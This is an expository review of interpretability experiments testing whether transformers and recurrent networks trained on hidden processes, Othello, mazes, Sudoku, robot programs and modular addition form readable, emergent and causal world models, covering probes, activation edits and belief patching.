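Their other process, RRXOR, avoids the problem with emergence. It emits two random bits, then a third that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they match, and then starts again. A predictor that knows where each group of three begins will hold one belief about the process's state after a first bit of 0 and another after a first bit of 1. Under both beliefs the second bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so no function of the next-symbol probabilities can distinguish them. But they lead to different forecasts for the third bit once the second is known: if the second is 1, the third will be 1 after a first bit of 0, and 0 after a first bit of 1.

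The process has five hidden states, and a predictor who doesn't know where the groups begin can have 36 different beliefs. Shai and colleagues couldn't read these beliefs well from any single layer, but they could after joining the activations of all the layers at a token into one list. As a check, they compared the distances between beliefs with the distances between the corresponding points in the network and found an R² of 0.95. The same comparison using distances between next-symbol forecasts gave an R² of 0.31.

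Later tokens also receive information from other tokens, so the joined list is not a full cut. But it contains everything they can retrieve from this one, which makes it a natural place for information that matters only later in the sequence. The RRXOR belief is thus readable from this list and emergent. It is probably also learned, since no linear function of two bits determines whether they differ. However, a longer list gives a linear fit more inputs, so an untrained network of the same size would be an important comparison. Shai and colleagues did find that the fit improved as prediction improved.

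A transformer can do the task without the linear encoding. Rick Goldstein chose a transformer's weights by hand so that it predicts RRXOR perfectly, and Shai and colleagues report that its activations do not contain the beliefs in linear form. Infinitely many hidden processes can generate the same sequences, and Shai and colleagues expect networks to represent beliefs about the states of the smallest one, which may not be the one that produced the data.

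### Building beliefs from sums

Attention is the step in which a transformer combines information from different tokens. For each token, an attention head computes a weighted average of vectors from that token and earlier ones. This doesn't fit Bayesian updating well, because attention adds up contributions from all the symbols at once, while Bayesian updating takes the symbols one at a time, multiplying the current belief by the new evidence and rescaling the result.

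In the earlier two-state process, for example, a single 1 raises the probability of state A from 0.5 to 0.74, a shift of 0.24. With no further evidence, this shift would shrink to 0.8 times its previous size at each step, because the process may switch states. Attention could give each 1 a positive shift and each 0 a negative one, shrink the older shifts at this rate, and add them all.

| Symbols so far | 0.5 plus the shifts | Exact belief in state A |
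|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.740 | 0.740 |
| 1, 0 | 0.452 | 0.433 |
| 0, 1 | 0.548 | 0.567 |
| 1, 1 | 0.932 | 0.835 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1.086 | 0.862 |

The sums put the sequences in the right order, but the last sum is greater than 1, so it can't be a probability. A later part of the network would have to correct it. *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations* (Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues, 2025) proposed and tested a mechanism in which attention performs a partial version of Bayesian updating within limits of this kind.

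### Three walkers on one grid

Adding up contributions is exact if the state is a sum. In *Predictive Statistics Shape Emergent World Representations of Grid Walkers*, Brenner, Knösche and Scherf trained networks on such a process. A walker starts at (0, 0) on a square grid, moves left, right, up or down at each of 20 steps, and must finish at a specified point. The network sees up to eight moves and predicts the next one. The task has three versions.

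| Walker | Endpoint | Obstacles |
|---|---|---|
| L | (0, 0) | none |
| D | (−4, 0) or (4, 0), with equal probability | none |
| O | (0, 0) | (−3, 0), (−1, 0), (1, 0) and (3, 0) |

Once the endpoint is fixed, every walk that reaches it and avoids the obstacles is equally likely. Two walks that have reached the same position after the same number of moves therefore have the same possible continuations, with the same probabilities. So the time t and the position (x, y) are a sufficient statistic for the whole future. This is true for all three walkers, which move on the same grid and differ only in their task.

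For walker L, the probabilities of the next move have a simple formula. Let u = x + y and v = x − y. A move right raises both by 1, a move left lowers both by 1, a move up raises u and lowers v, and a move down does the opposite. The walk then splits into two independent walks on a line, one for u and one for v. Since u must return to 0 in the remaining τ steps, (τ − u)/2 of them must raise it. All orders of the steps are equally likely, so the next one raises u with probability (τ − u)/(2τ). The same formula holds for v.

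Suppose walker L is at (2, 0) after eight moves. Then u and v are both 2 and τ is 12, so u and v each rise with probability 5/12 and fall with probability 7/12. The walker moves left with probability (7/12)² = 0.34, right with probability (5/12)² = 0.17, and up or down with probability 0.24 each. If it had reached (2, 0) after only two moves, it would have more time to return, so the probability of moving left would be 0.31.

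Brenner and colleagues summarize such forecasts in three numbers, the *effective field* q = (q_u, q_v, q_uv):

log P(move) − average = −q_u Δu − q_v Δv − q_uv ΔuΔv

Here Δu and Δv are the changes in u and v, each 1 or −1, and the average is over the log-probabilities of the four moves. q_uv is zero for walker L, because the two line walks are independent, but usually nonzero for walker D. For example, when walker D is at (0, 0) after eight moves, left and right have a probability of 0.28 each, and up and down 0.22 each, because both possible endpoints lie to the side.

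The effective field contains everything needed to predict the next move but less than the full state. For example, Walker L makes each move with probability 0.25 whenever it is at (0, 0), whether it has taken two moves or eight. The field is the same at both times, but the rest of the walk differs. The researchers could compare the state with the field to test whether a network represents the grid or only the probabilities of the next move.

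### A state followed by a forecast

Brenner and colleagues trained 36 transformers with one or two layers, and all of them came within 0.015 percent of the lowest possible prediction error. Each layer applies attention, then a small network that processes each token separately. After the first attention step, a linear function of the activations gave x/t, y/t and log t, which together determine the time and position, with an R² between 0.84 and 0.99 on states left out of the fit. After the first layer's small network, the same fit was worse, with an R² between 0.08 and 0.86. The effective field could not be read cleanly just after attention, but it could be read almost perfectly near the output. It must be readable there because the last activations determine the log-probabilities linearly.

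Brenner and colleagues also fitted the reverse function, which predicts the activations after attention from x/t, y/t and log t. Its R² was between 0.86 and 0.99, so these three numbers account for most of the variation in those activations, whereas an ordinary probe could succeed even if the state were a small part of them. However, they first averaged the activations over all the walks that led to the same state. The averaging removes any trace of the particular route, so this fit can't show that the network has discarded the route.

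The evidence for that comes from the attention heads, which each give nearly equal weight to all the moves so far. The vector a head takes from each move is the sum of a part for the direction and a part for the position in the sequence. The four direction parts lie in a plane, with left opposite right and up opposite down, so opposite moves cancel in the average. For the moves right, right, up and left, the average displacement is (1/4, 1/4), which is (x/t, y/t). The average of the position parts depends only on t and roughly follows log t. Because attention averages the vectors instead of adding them, the network encodes x/t rather than x.

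The result was much the same for all three walkers. Brenner and colleagues compared networks with linear centred kernel alignment, a score that is 1 if two networks arrange the same states in the same shape, up to rotation and scale. After the first attention step, networks trained on different walkers generally scored between 0.95 and 0.97, about the same as networks trained on the same walker. One-layer networks trained on walker O were less similar to the others, but still scored at least 0.72. Their similarity to networks trained on walker L fell from 0.82 before the small network to 0.43 after it. The activations first represent the grid that the tasks share and later represent each walker's next move.

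The obstacles provide a test of emergence. At (−2, 0), (0, 0) and (2, 0), walker O has obstacles on its left and right, so it moves up or down with equal probability. The forecast of its next move is therefore the same at all three positions, even though only (0, 0) is the endpoint. The activations after attention still distinguished the positions. No function of the forecast could recover the state, so the state is emergent.

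It is less clear that the state is learned. The coordinate x is a linear function of the input, the number of moves to the right minus the number to the left. No single linear function gives x/t for walks of every length, because a first move to the right adds 1 to x/t after one move but only 1/2 after two. So the network's version of the position, x/t, satisfies the condition only because of the division by t, much as the counter's cell with three bits satisfies it only when we place the cells on a circle.

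### Whether the forecast depends on the state

Brenner and colleagues constructed artificial grids of activations from the three numbers and passed them through the later layers. The layers bent these grids step by step into the shape of each walker's outputs. This illustrates the transformation from state to forecast but doesn't measure its accuracy. It was the closest they came to replacing the encoded state and comparing the new forecast with the correct one.

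The structure of the networks still provides some causal evidence. In a one-layer transformer, earlier moves can affect the output only through attention. If attention passes on only the average displacement and a function of time, then two sequences of moves that end at the same position can produce different forecasts only if their latest moves differ, because the latest move also reaches the output through the residual connection. The forecasts are almost optimal, so the latest move can have little separate effect. This argument is stronger than a successful probe because it rules out other routes through the network. However, it is approximate because the attention weights are only nearly equal, and it is less direct for two-layer networks.

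An intervention could test the whole claim, because φ2, the function from the state to the forecast, is known exactly. Suppose walker L is at (0, 0) after eight moves, and an experimenter changes the encoded position to (2, 0). The probability of moving left should rise from 0.25 to 0.34, and the other three probabilities should change to match the formula. If the intervention worked for every state, the world model would be causally complete.

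Recurrent networks can predict well without the same two stages. Brenner and colleagues trained 60 of them on the walks, and they predicted as well as the transformers, except that some of the smallest did slightly worse on walker O. Linear functions recovered both the state and the effective field from their activations. But the reverse fit, from the state to the activations, had an R² of only 0.48 to 0.79, so the activations mixed the state with much other variation. This difference from the transformers is surprising, because a transformer depends less on storing the position than a recurrent network does. But the transformer's averaging makes the position easy to compute and leaves it in a separate stage.

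### Two meanings of "factor"

The experiments below test whether networks *factor* a state, meaning they split it into parts and store each part separately. A computation *factors through* a state if the state's value determines the result, and neither property implies the other.

Suppose a network tracks two four-cell ring counters and reports whether both are on cell 0. It could have one activation for each of the sixteen pairs of cells and compute its answer from these activations. The computation then factors through the pair of cells, although the network hasn't split the pair into separate representations. Another network could store each counter's cell in a separate set of four activations but look up its answer in a table of input strings. That network has split the state but doesn't use the parts to compute its answer.

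Whether a network splits its belief into components still matters for finding world models. A probe can read one component from either a joint code, which has a probability for every combination of hidden states, or a code that stores each component separately. But an experimenter who wants to change the belief about one component without changing the others needs to know how the network stores them.

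### Five processes in one stream of tokens

In their 2026 paper on factored representations, Shai and colleagues ran five processes in parallel and combined their outputs into single tokens. Three were Mess3 processes, which have three symbols each, and two were Bloch Walks, which have four. In both kinds of process, summaries of the past vary in two dimensions. The combined vocabulary had 3³ × 4² = 432 tokens and a start marker. The network received each token as a single number, which didn't show which five symbols the token combined.

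The joint code has 242 dimensions, 135 of which would account for 95 percent of the variance, while the separate code has only 10. The number of dimensions needed to account for 95 percent of the variance in the transformer's activations fell from about 100 before training to 11 after it. Networks with up to 480 activations per token gave similar results, even though they were more than large enough to represent the joint code.

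To locate the parts, Shai and colleagues varied the symbols of one process while holding the other four fixed, and found the directions in which the activations changed. The directions for different processes were nearly perpendicular. Counted separately, the dimensions for the five processes added up to 14, and together they spanned 12, so they overlapped little. The separation was already present in the token embeddings, before any other computation. The embeddings varied in about 12 dimensions, the number needed to encode each process's symbols separately, with two dimensions for each process with three symbols and three for each process with four.

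Another experiment replaced some of the tokens with random ones. A predictor can't be sure which tokens are genuine, so its beliefs about the five processes depend on one another. If a token contains a very unlikely symbol for one process, the whole token is probably random, so its symbols for the other four deserve less weight too. A separate code can't store these dependencies, and forecasts based on it are slightly worse. At every noise level, the networks still reached about 10 dimensions within a few hundred training steps. With 20 percent noise they stayed close to that number, and with more noise the number slowly grew. Training appears to favour the separate code even when it loses some information. Recurrent networks also tended to use separate codes, but the pattern was less clear in larger ones.

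These experiments establish that the beliefs are readable and show how the network arranges them. Comparison with untrained networks suggests that training produced this arrangement. The beliefs are not emergent, for the same reason as in the experiment with Mess3 alone. The experiments measured activations without intervening on them, so they show that the network splits the state but not that its output depends on the parts.

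### Agents that respond to each other

Ehrlich and colleagues extended the experiment to processes that influence one another. Each of two agents has a hidden memory, takes the other's latest action as input and responds with its own action. Each pair of actions is one token in the network's input. In the main experiment, one agent was a Mess3 process and the other, fractal2, had two hidden states and two symbols. Each agent's input determined which of several sets of probabilities the agent used next.

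Because the network sees both actions, a separate code again loses no information, and the number of dimensions it saves grows quickly with the number of agents. In a version modelled on the game of telephone, each agent passes its action to the next. With three memory states and three actions per agent, the separate code for N agents needs 8N dimensions, compared with 9^N − 1 for the joint code.

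| Agents | Separate code | Joint code |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16 | 80 |
| 3 | 24 | 728 |
| 4 | 32 | 6,560 |
| 5 | 40 | 59,048 |

Here too, most of the variance lies in fewer dimensions. Capturing 95 percent of the joint code's variance takes 19, 52 and 124 dimensions for three, four and five agents. The separate code takes far fewer, and the trained transformers stayed within one dimension of its figures.

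For the main pair of agents, linear functions of the final activations predicted both beliefs with an R² of at least 0.992. The fit disappeared when Ehrlich and colleagues shuffled the beliefs among the sequences. But when they swapped the roles of the two agents, an untrained network already reached an R² of at least 0.83, and training raised it to at least 0.998. A random network can reach this level because sums of contributions from recent symbols approximate beliefs fairly closely, as in the two-state example. Only the improvement over the untrained network is evidence of a learned world model. That improvement is still substantial, since the unexplained variance fell from at most 17 percent to at most 0.2 percent.

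The two parts also need not correspond to two real agents. Ehrlich and colleagues prove that any process that emits pairs of symbols can be described as two agents responding to each other. Finding separate beliefs about two agents inside a network would therefore show at most that this description is compact, not that two agents produced the data.

### Replacing one belief at a time

Unlike the other studies, this one tested whether the output depends on the beliefs. Ehrlich and colleagues call their intervention *belief patching*. They first fitted a function that predicts the final activations z from the beliefs b1 and b2 about the two agents:

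z ≈ c + E1b1 + E2b2

Here c is a constant list, and the matrices E1 and E2 turn each belief into a pattern of activations. To change the first belief from b1 to b1′, a belief taken from another sequence, they added E1(b1′ − b1) to the activations. They then ran the rest of the network and compared its forecast with the exact forecast for b1′ and b2. Often no real sequence would produce this pair of beliefs, so the test covers activations outside the normal range, as the causal condition requires.

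They measured success with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are the same and grows as they become more different. On average, the edits removed about 98 percent of the divergence between the network's forecast and the correct one. Ehrlich and colleagues had excluded edits that should hardly change the forecast, so easy cases like those that gave the bypass network its 78 percent couldn't inflate the result. Partial changes to a belief moved the forecast to the appropriate point between the old and the new one.

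A probe finds directions from which a belief can be read, but Ehrlich and colleagues report that these directions sometimes mirrored the belief while having little effect on the output. Such directions are the trained counterparts of the idle activations in the enlarged lookup network. Patching worked well only when the researchers used the directions in which the activations changed with the belief.

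The edits did not work for every process. Two pairs of agents included a process called sns, which has two hidden states and emits a 1 only on one of the transitions between them. In one pair, the edits closed 74 percent of the gap for the Mess3 agent and 90 percent for sns. In the other, they closed 69 percent for sns and −41 percent for Mess3, meaning the edit left the forecast further from the target than no edit at all. A modified edit that avoided the directions for the other agent's belief raised the Mess3 figure only to 14 percent. Overlap between the two sets of directions doesn't explain the failure, because the edits worked well in other pairs with similar overlap. Ehrlich and colleagues do not settle on a cause.

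Even the successful edits test only the end of the computation, because they change the last layer's activations, which the network then only rescales and converts to probabilities. The results therefore support a causal world model at that cut, where the next forecast follows from the two beliefs. They don't show that earlier layers use one belief to compute the next, or that a changed belief would affect forecasts several symbols later. Testing for these effects would require patching an earlier layer and then giving the network more symbols.

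Finally, Ehrlich and colleagues varied the observation function α while keeping the world the same. They constructed pairs of agents with five memory states each and trained some networks on both agents' actions and others on only one agent's. When an agent's actions are hidden, a predictor no longer has access to the input the other agent received. Uncertainty about one agent's memory then becomes connected with uncertainty about the other's, so encoding each memory separately is no longer enough. Capturing 95 percent of the variance in the exact beliefs took 8 dimensions when both agents' actions were visible and about 22 when one agent's were hidden. For the networks, the average rose from 16 dimensions to 27 or 28, with an increase in all ten comparisons.

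## Experiments on games, programs and arithmetic

In a board game, a simple program or a sum, the rules determine the state exactly from the input, whereas in the random processes even an ideal predictor could usually assign only probabilities to the hidden states. For these tasks, φ1 is therefore a short calculation, and researchers can check every readout against the right answer. In *LLMs and World Models, Part 2*, Melanie Mitchell calls two studies of the board game Othello perhaps the most widely cited evidence that language models develop world models.

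### Othello without a board

Two players take turns placing black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board that starts with four discs in the centre. A move is legal only if it encloses at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own discs. The enclosed discs then change colour. A list of moves shows directly which squares are occupied, but finding the discs' colours requires replaying the game, since a disc can change colour many times.

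In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, to predict the next move in a game of Othello from the moves so far. The input had 60 possible tokens, one for each square where a player can place a disc, and the training data did not include the board, the disc colours or the rules. One version learned from 20 million games of random legal moves, and the other from about 112,000 championship games.

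On new games, the version trained on random games ranked an illegal move first 0.01 percent of the time. The rate was 5.17 percent for the championship version and 93.29 percent for an untrained network. To test for memorization, Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained a network without any games that opened with C5, one of the four possible first moves. It made errors 0.02 percent of the time on games it couldn't have memorized. Different orders of moves can lead to the same board, so the missing games may have shared some boards with the training games. But this overlap couldn't have helped a table of move sequences like the one for tic-tac-toe.

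They then fitted probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. The table gives the error rate at the best layer.

| Network | Linear probe | Two-layer probe |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 26.7% | 25.4% |
| Trained on championship games | 23.6% | 9.4% |
| Trained on random games | 20.4% | 1.7% |

The two-layer probe is more flexible than the linear probe, but it probably did not compute the board state itself, because on the untrained network it did hardly better than the linear probe. Li, Hopkins and colleagues concluded that Othello-GPT represents the board in an essentially nonlinear way.

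### Mine and theirs

*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) found a linear readout in the same network by labelling each disc as belonging to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"), instead of as black or white. With these labels, a linear probe was 90.9 percent accurate at the first layer and 99.6 percent at the seventh. With black and white as labels, its accuracy never exceeded 75 percent.

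To see how relabelling can make such a difference, let s be 1 for a black disc and −1 for a white one, and let t be 1 when Black is about to move and −1 when White is. The disc belongs to the player about to move when st = 1. Suppose the activations contain st and t along separate directions. The colour is their product, since (st)t = s. No linear function of two numbers gives their product for all four combinations of 1 and −1, but a two-layer probe can compute it. So whether a linear probe can read the board depends on how M is written, as we saw when we moved the ring counter's cells from a line to a circle. The new labels also suit the task better, because the rule for legal moves is the same for both players once discs are labelled "mine" or "yours".

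The network learns only part of the world model. Li, Hopkins and colleagues noted that whether a square is occupied is a linear function of the moves. Nanda and colleagues found that the network obtains this information through attention heads in the first layer, which copy the earlier moves to the current token. A probe distinguishes empty from occupied squares with 76.8 percent accuracy before this step and 98.9 percent after it.

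Some heads attend only to the current player's moves and others only to the opponent's, so the network should also be able to work out easily who first placed a disc on a square. That player still owns every disc that has changed colour an even number of times, which may explain much of the probe's 90.9 percent accuracy at the first layer. The fall in the error rate from 9.1 to 0.4 percent over the following layers is better evidence that the network accounts for flips. A probe also identified the discs flipped by the latest move, with an F1 score (which combines missed cases and false alarms) of 97 percent at its best layer.

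### Changing the board inside the network

Neither readout shows that the network uses the board to choose moves. To test this, Li, Hopkins and colleagues changed one disc in the network's internal board and checked whether the predictions matched the legal moves on the altered board. They edited the activations x of the last token in small steps that made the probe report the altered board B′:

x′ = x − α ∂L(p(x), B′)/∂x

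Here p is the probe, L measures how far its output is from B′, and α is the step size. For an altered board with N legal moves, they took the network's N most probable moves and counted the illegal moves among them and the legal moves missing from them.

Nanda and colleagues replaced this procedure with a single addition. They added the probe's "mine" direction to the activations to give a disc to the current player, and the "empty" direction to remove a disc.

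| Edit | Errors without the edit | Errors with the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Change a colour, using the two-layer probe | 2.68 | 0.12 |
| The same, on boards that no legal game can reach | 2.59 | 0.06 |
| Change a disc's owner, using a linear direction | 2.72 | 0.10 |
| Remove a disc, using a linear direction | 2.73 | 0.02 |

After an edit, every illegal move among the top N displaces a legal one, so each wrong move counts as two errors. An average of 0.12 errors per board therefore means about six wrong moves per hundred boards.

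The boards that no legal game can reach are the most informative case, because the causal equation must hold even for activations that no input produces. The network's predictions for these boards still followed the rules of Othello. It could not have learned them from any sequence of moves, and a lookup table would have no entry for such boards.

### Why one edit is not enough

Li, Hopkins and colleagues got their best results by making these edits at five layers in succession, while Nanda and colleagues added their directions at every layer. In one example from the first study, an edit at the fifth layer alone changed the colour of the disc on C4, but a probe at the sixth layer decoded the original colour again. When the experimenters repeated the edit at later layers, the network no longer reversed it.

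The reversal happens because the edit changes only the last token's activation, while the activations of the earlier moves still encode the original game. At the next layer, attention combines these activations again and restores the old colour. Repeating the edit at later layers overrides each restoration until too few layers remain to undo it.

Repeating the edit across layers makes it effective but harder to interpret. The edits don't test the causal equation at any single cut or show which of the edited layers used the new board. A better test would change one square at a single layer, in every token that carries information about that square, and leave everything else unchanged.

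### How much of the output the board explains

The board is emergent because many boards allow the same legal moves, so even perfect predictions of legal moves don't reveal it. It is also causal, where A, the aspect of the output, is the set of legal moves.

The "mine" and "yours" board representation may be nearly causally complete in the version of the network trained on random games. According to Nanda and colleagues, those games choose uniformly among the legal moves, so an ideal network would give each legal move the same probability. The board fully determines these ideal probabilities. But the experiments measured only which moves ranked highest after an edit to the representation, so the network's probabilities could still depend on other features of the game.

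The version trained on championship games has to predict more than which moves are legal. Li, Hopkins and colleagues changed each square in turn and recorded how far the probability of the network's most probable move fell. In the version trained on random games, the squares that mattered were almost exactly those that made the move legal. In the championship version, many other squares mattered too, plausibly because experts choose moves by looking at the whole position. A φ2 for that network would have to describe human strategy, and nobody has written down such a φ2.

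### Heuristics beside the board

If the network always computed the legal moves from its representation of the board, the correct board should appear in an earlier layer than the correct moves. Nanda and colleagues recorded the first layer at which probes got all 64 squares right and the first at which the network's top moves were all legal. From around move 30, the legal moves sometimes appeared in an earlier layer than the correct board, and this became more common towards the end of the game.

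Late in a game, few squares are empty and a larger share of them are legal moves, so the network could often succeed with a simpler rule, such as checking whether an empty square has opponent's discs around it. Requiring all 64 squares to be right is strict, since most moves depend on only a few of them, but less strict versions of the test gave similar results. Yet edits to the board still worked in 1,000 late positions, with an average of 0.112 errors. Nanda and colleagues therefore suggest that the network runs several circuits at once, only some of which use the board.

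In their paper on the definition, Li and colleagues cite this study and another from 2023, by Chiu, Hazineh and Zhang, as evidence that Othello-GPT relies on various brittle heuristics despite having a world model. A 2024 post, *OthelloGPT Learned a Bag of Heuristics*, described even how the model calculates the board as a large collection of rules, each for particular squares and situations.

Heuristics that calculate the board belong to f1. The definition doesn't restrict how f1 works, so a board assembled from hundreds of local rules is still a world model wherever the rules give the right answer. They will probably give the wrong board in unusual positions that no rule covers, and there the first equation, φ1 = g∘f1∘α, fails. Heuristics that find legal moves without using the board belong to f2. They can make the causal equation fail even when the readout is perfect, because part of the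 output no longer depends on M.

### Othello with larger language models

Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on Othello, including T5, Mistral, LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5. They measured how often the models produced an illegal move when asked for one move and when asked for two in a row. The table gives the range of these rates for models not pretrained on language.

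| Training games | One move | Two moves |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 random games | 36–74% | 71–88% |
| 2 million random games | 8–16% | 26–36% |
| All random games | under 0.1% | 2.8–5.5% |
| All championship games | 3.6–5.7% | 22–28% |

Previous training on language usually made the results worse. The two-move error rates are surprisingly high, since if each move failed less than once in a thousand times, two in a row should fail about twice in a thousand at most. This may be because the models are less reliable in positions that result from the moves they rank highest than in positions from the recorded games.

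Yuan and Søgaard also tried to avoid the weaknesses of probes by comparing the models with one another. They looked for a linear map between the last-layer activations of two models and measured how similar the two sets were after the mapping. In some cases the similarity reached 99 percent, even when the procedure had no information about which activations came from the same position. They regard this as considerably stronger evidence for a world model than the earlier studies provided.

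I doubt that the comparison is stronger evidence. The last activations are only one step from the predictions, so two models that have learned which moves are legal must resemble each other there to some extent, even if neither uses a board. The comparison also involved no interventions. It supports the claim that different architectures learn similar representations of the game, but the edits of 2022 and 2023 are still better evidence that a network uses the board.

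*Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) suggests that models with good average results can still have serious gaps. It tested board-game models with 86 million parameters, each with a probe for the board, against opponents that choose moves to expose errors. Across 1,000 ten-move openings, at least one of these opponents succeeded almost every time against most of the models. For these models, a world model that looks accurate on ordinary games is at best local.

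### Mazes, Sudoku and the Tower of Hanoi

An error in such a test could come from f1, if the network computes the wrong state, or from f2, if it uses the right state badly. *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks* (2024) gives an example of the first problem. When the experimenters switched on maze features directly in the activations, the networks could handle more features at once than appeared in training. The networks would have failed if the same maze had been described in the input. So the part of the network that uses the maze generalized further than the part that constructs it from the input, and testing only the outputs would have underestimated how well the network can use the maze.

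In a Tower of Hanoi puzzle, the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. Solutions are long, so a network that writes one out must track the puzzle's state correctly for many steps. Pereira and Zuidema studied this in *Transformers Struggle to Use Their Emergent World Models* (2026). According to a summary by Ehrlich and colleagues, models can encode a geometrically faithful world model but fail to maintain it through a reasoning trace. Putting the earlier representation back into the activations partly restored their performance.

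That recovery is evidence that later steps can use the state when it is available. It also means that a probe can succeed at the beginning of a solution even if the state is lost by the middle, so for long tasks researchers need to test the readout at every step. The recovery is only partial, and the rest of the failure remains unexplained.

Sudoku raises the different problem of what to count as the state. Kniazev and Fijalkow (2026), in *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models*, trained an eight-layer transformer on Sudoku solutions written out step by step. They found that it organizes information by rows, columns and boxes instead of cell by cell, although the digit in each of the 81 cells is the obvious choice of state.

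This fits the puzzle's rules, which allow a 5 in an empty cell only if the cell's row, column and box do not yet contain one. Three yes-or-no facts therefore determine whether a 5 is allowed. Each fact is a simple sum over cells, since a row contains a 5 if one of its nine cells does. But knowing that a row contains a 5 doesn't reveal which cell holds it. A researcher who probed only for the contents of single cells might get poor results and conclude that the network has no world model, much as the first Othello study missed the linear readout by probing for black and white.

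### Programs for a robot

The meaning of each instruction in a programming language is a convention that an experimenter can change, whereas a game has fixed rules. Charles Jin and Martin Rinard used this in *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs* (2024). They trained a transformer on short programs that steer a robot around a grid. Each training text contained several pairs of grids from before and after the program ran, followed by the program itself, but never the grids in between. By the end of training, the model wrote a correct program for 92.4 percent of new tasks.

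Jin and Rinard probed the activations after each instruction for the robot's resulting state, such as the direction it faced. The probes became more accurate as training progressed. However, the activations might have held only a list of the instructions so far, with the probe computing the state from that list. The robot's direction is a ring counter, since four right turns return it to its original direction.

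To test whether the activations held the program's states or only a list of its instructions, they kept the trained network and its activations unchanged but gave the instructions new meanings. They then calculated the states each program would pass through under the new meanings and trained new probes to extract those states from the activations. The new probes should do as well as the original ones if the activations held only the instructions, and worse if the activations held the original states. The new probes did markedly worse than the original ones.

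The new meanings have to be chosen so that the robot's new direction can't be worked out from its old one. If the new language only exchanged left and right, a robot that starts facing north would face west whenever it used to face east, and vice versa, while north and south would stay the same. A probe could then translate the old direction into the new one without executing anything, and would do equally well on both languages. Exchanging "turn right" with "move forward" avoids this problem, because the new direction then depends on how many forward moves the program contains.

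The control is more specific than random labels, since the new language has rules of the same kind and complexity as the old one. It is still not perfectly fair, because the programs in the data do something purposeful in the original language but might mostly drive the robot into walls in the new one. One set of states could then be harder to predict than the other for reasons unrelated to the network.

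More important, this intervention changes the probe's labels but not the network's computation. It supports the claims that the states are readable and that the network, rather than the probe, has done much of the interpreting. It doesn't show that the model uses the states to choose its next instruction, so the causal condition remains untested, and the experiment doesn't measure how much of the output the states explain. The states are probably emergent, because little can be inferred about the robot's position from the next instruction. A fair test of whether they are learned would include a comparison with a probe given the first and last grids and the list of instructions but no activations, since the input already contains those grids.

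### Addition as rotation

Li and colleagues name modular addition as a possible case of a causally complete world model. Modular addition works like the hours on a clock, where five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock. Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers modulo 113 and worked out its algorithm in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023). The network trained on 30 percent of the 12,769 pairs of numbers and eventually gave the right answer for the rest.

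The network turns each number into an angle. For a frequency k, with w = 2πk/113, the number a becomes the point (cos wa, sin wa) on a circle, and adding b rotates this point by the angle wb. On a 12-hour clock face with k = 1, the number 9 is at 270 degrees and 5 is at 150. The angles add up to 420 degrees, which is the same as 60 degrees, the position of 2.

A network can't add angles directly when it stores them as points, but it can multiply and add coordinates:

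cos w(a + b) = cos wa cos wb − sin wa sin wb

sin w(a + b) = sin wa cos wb + cos wa sin wb

The last step gives every possible answer c a score, which is largest when c is the right answer:

cos w(a + b − c) = cos w(a + b) cos wc + sin w(a + b) sin wc

With a single frequency, the right answer would score 1 and the closest wrong answers 0.998. The network therefore uses five frequencies and adds the scores. Each frequency arranges the numbers around a circle in a different order, so a wrong answer that is close to the right one on one circle is usually far from it on another.

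These formulas explained about 95 percent of the variance in the network's scores. Nanda, Chan and colleagues also removed parts of the calculation to test whether the network depended on them. Removing the five frequencies ruined its performance, while removing all the others did no harm.

Here M consists of the five points for a + b, and a linear function can read them from the activations after the multiplication. They are learned as long as the input has a separate coordinate for each value of a and of b. Any linear function of such an input is a sum u(a) + v(b), and for every sum of this form,

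F(0, 0) + F(a, b) − F(a, 0) − F(0, b) = 0

But for F(a, b) = cos w(a + b), with a = 1 and b = 112, the left side is 2 − 2 cos w, which isn't zero. The separate points for a and b, however, are linear functions of the input, so a circle of numbers in the network's first layer is not a learned world model.

The points for a + b come close to being causally complete. They determine every answer and about 95 percent of the variance in the scores, and the network still works when the other frequencies are gone. What they lack is emergence, because the state is the answer. Even without looking at which score is highest, we can recover the points from all the scores by a linear function, since

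Σ_c cos(wc) cos w(a + b − c) = (113/2) cos w(a + b)

and the same is true of the sine. Othello has the opposite profile, with a state that the output doesn't reveal but that may not explain the whole output.

### A second algorithm for the same sums

Later in 2023, Zhong, Liu, Tegmark and Andreas found that other networks add in a different way. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, they call the rotation algorithm the Clock and the new one the Pizza. Both begin with numbers on a circle. But where the Clock multiplies coordinates, the Pizza takes the average of the two points:

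½(cos wa + cos wb, sin wa + sin wb) = cos(w(a − b)/2) · (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2))

The average lies in the direction halfway between the two numbers, and its distance from the centre depends on how far apart they are. Several pairs on the clock face add up to 2.

| Sum | Direction of the average | Distance from the centre |
|---|---|---|
| 1 + 1 | 30° | 1 |
| 9 + 5 | 210° | 0.5 |
| 11 + 3 | 30° | 0.5 |
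| 10 + 4 | none | 0 |

All these averages lie on one line through the centre, at 30 and 210 degrees. Each answer has its own line, so the network can find the answer by identifying the line, or the pair of opposite pizza slices, that contains the average. This fails for 10 + 4, because opposite numbers always average to the centre. With an odd modulus, no two numbers are exactly opposite, but some pairs come close and produce a weak signal. Using several frequencies helps, because numbers that are nearly opposite on one circle usually aren't on another.

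Transformers with ordinary attention tended to learn the Clock algorithm, and those that gave all tokens equal attention tended to learn the Pizza algorithm. Slightly different settings could change which of the two a network learned, and some networks ran several algorithms in parallel.

In the Clock, the scores depend only on a + b. In the Pizza, they also shrink by the factor |cos(w(a − b)/2)|, so two pairs with the same sum can have different scores. The sum still determines which answer scores highest, so it is a causal world model with that answer as A. But it isn't causally complete, because the full list of scores also depends on a − b. A linear probe for the Clock's points would be inaccurate in the Pizza because the activations contain those points only after the same shrinking.

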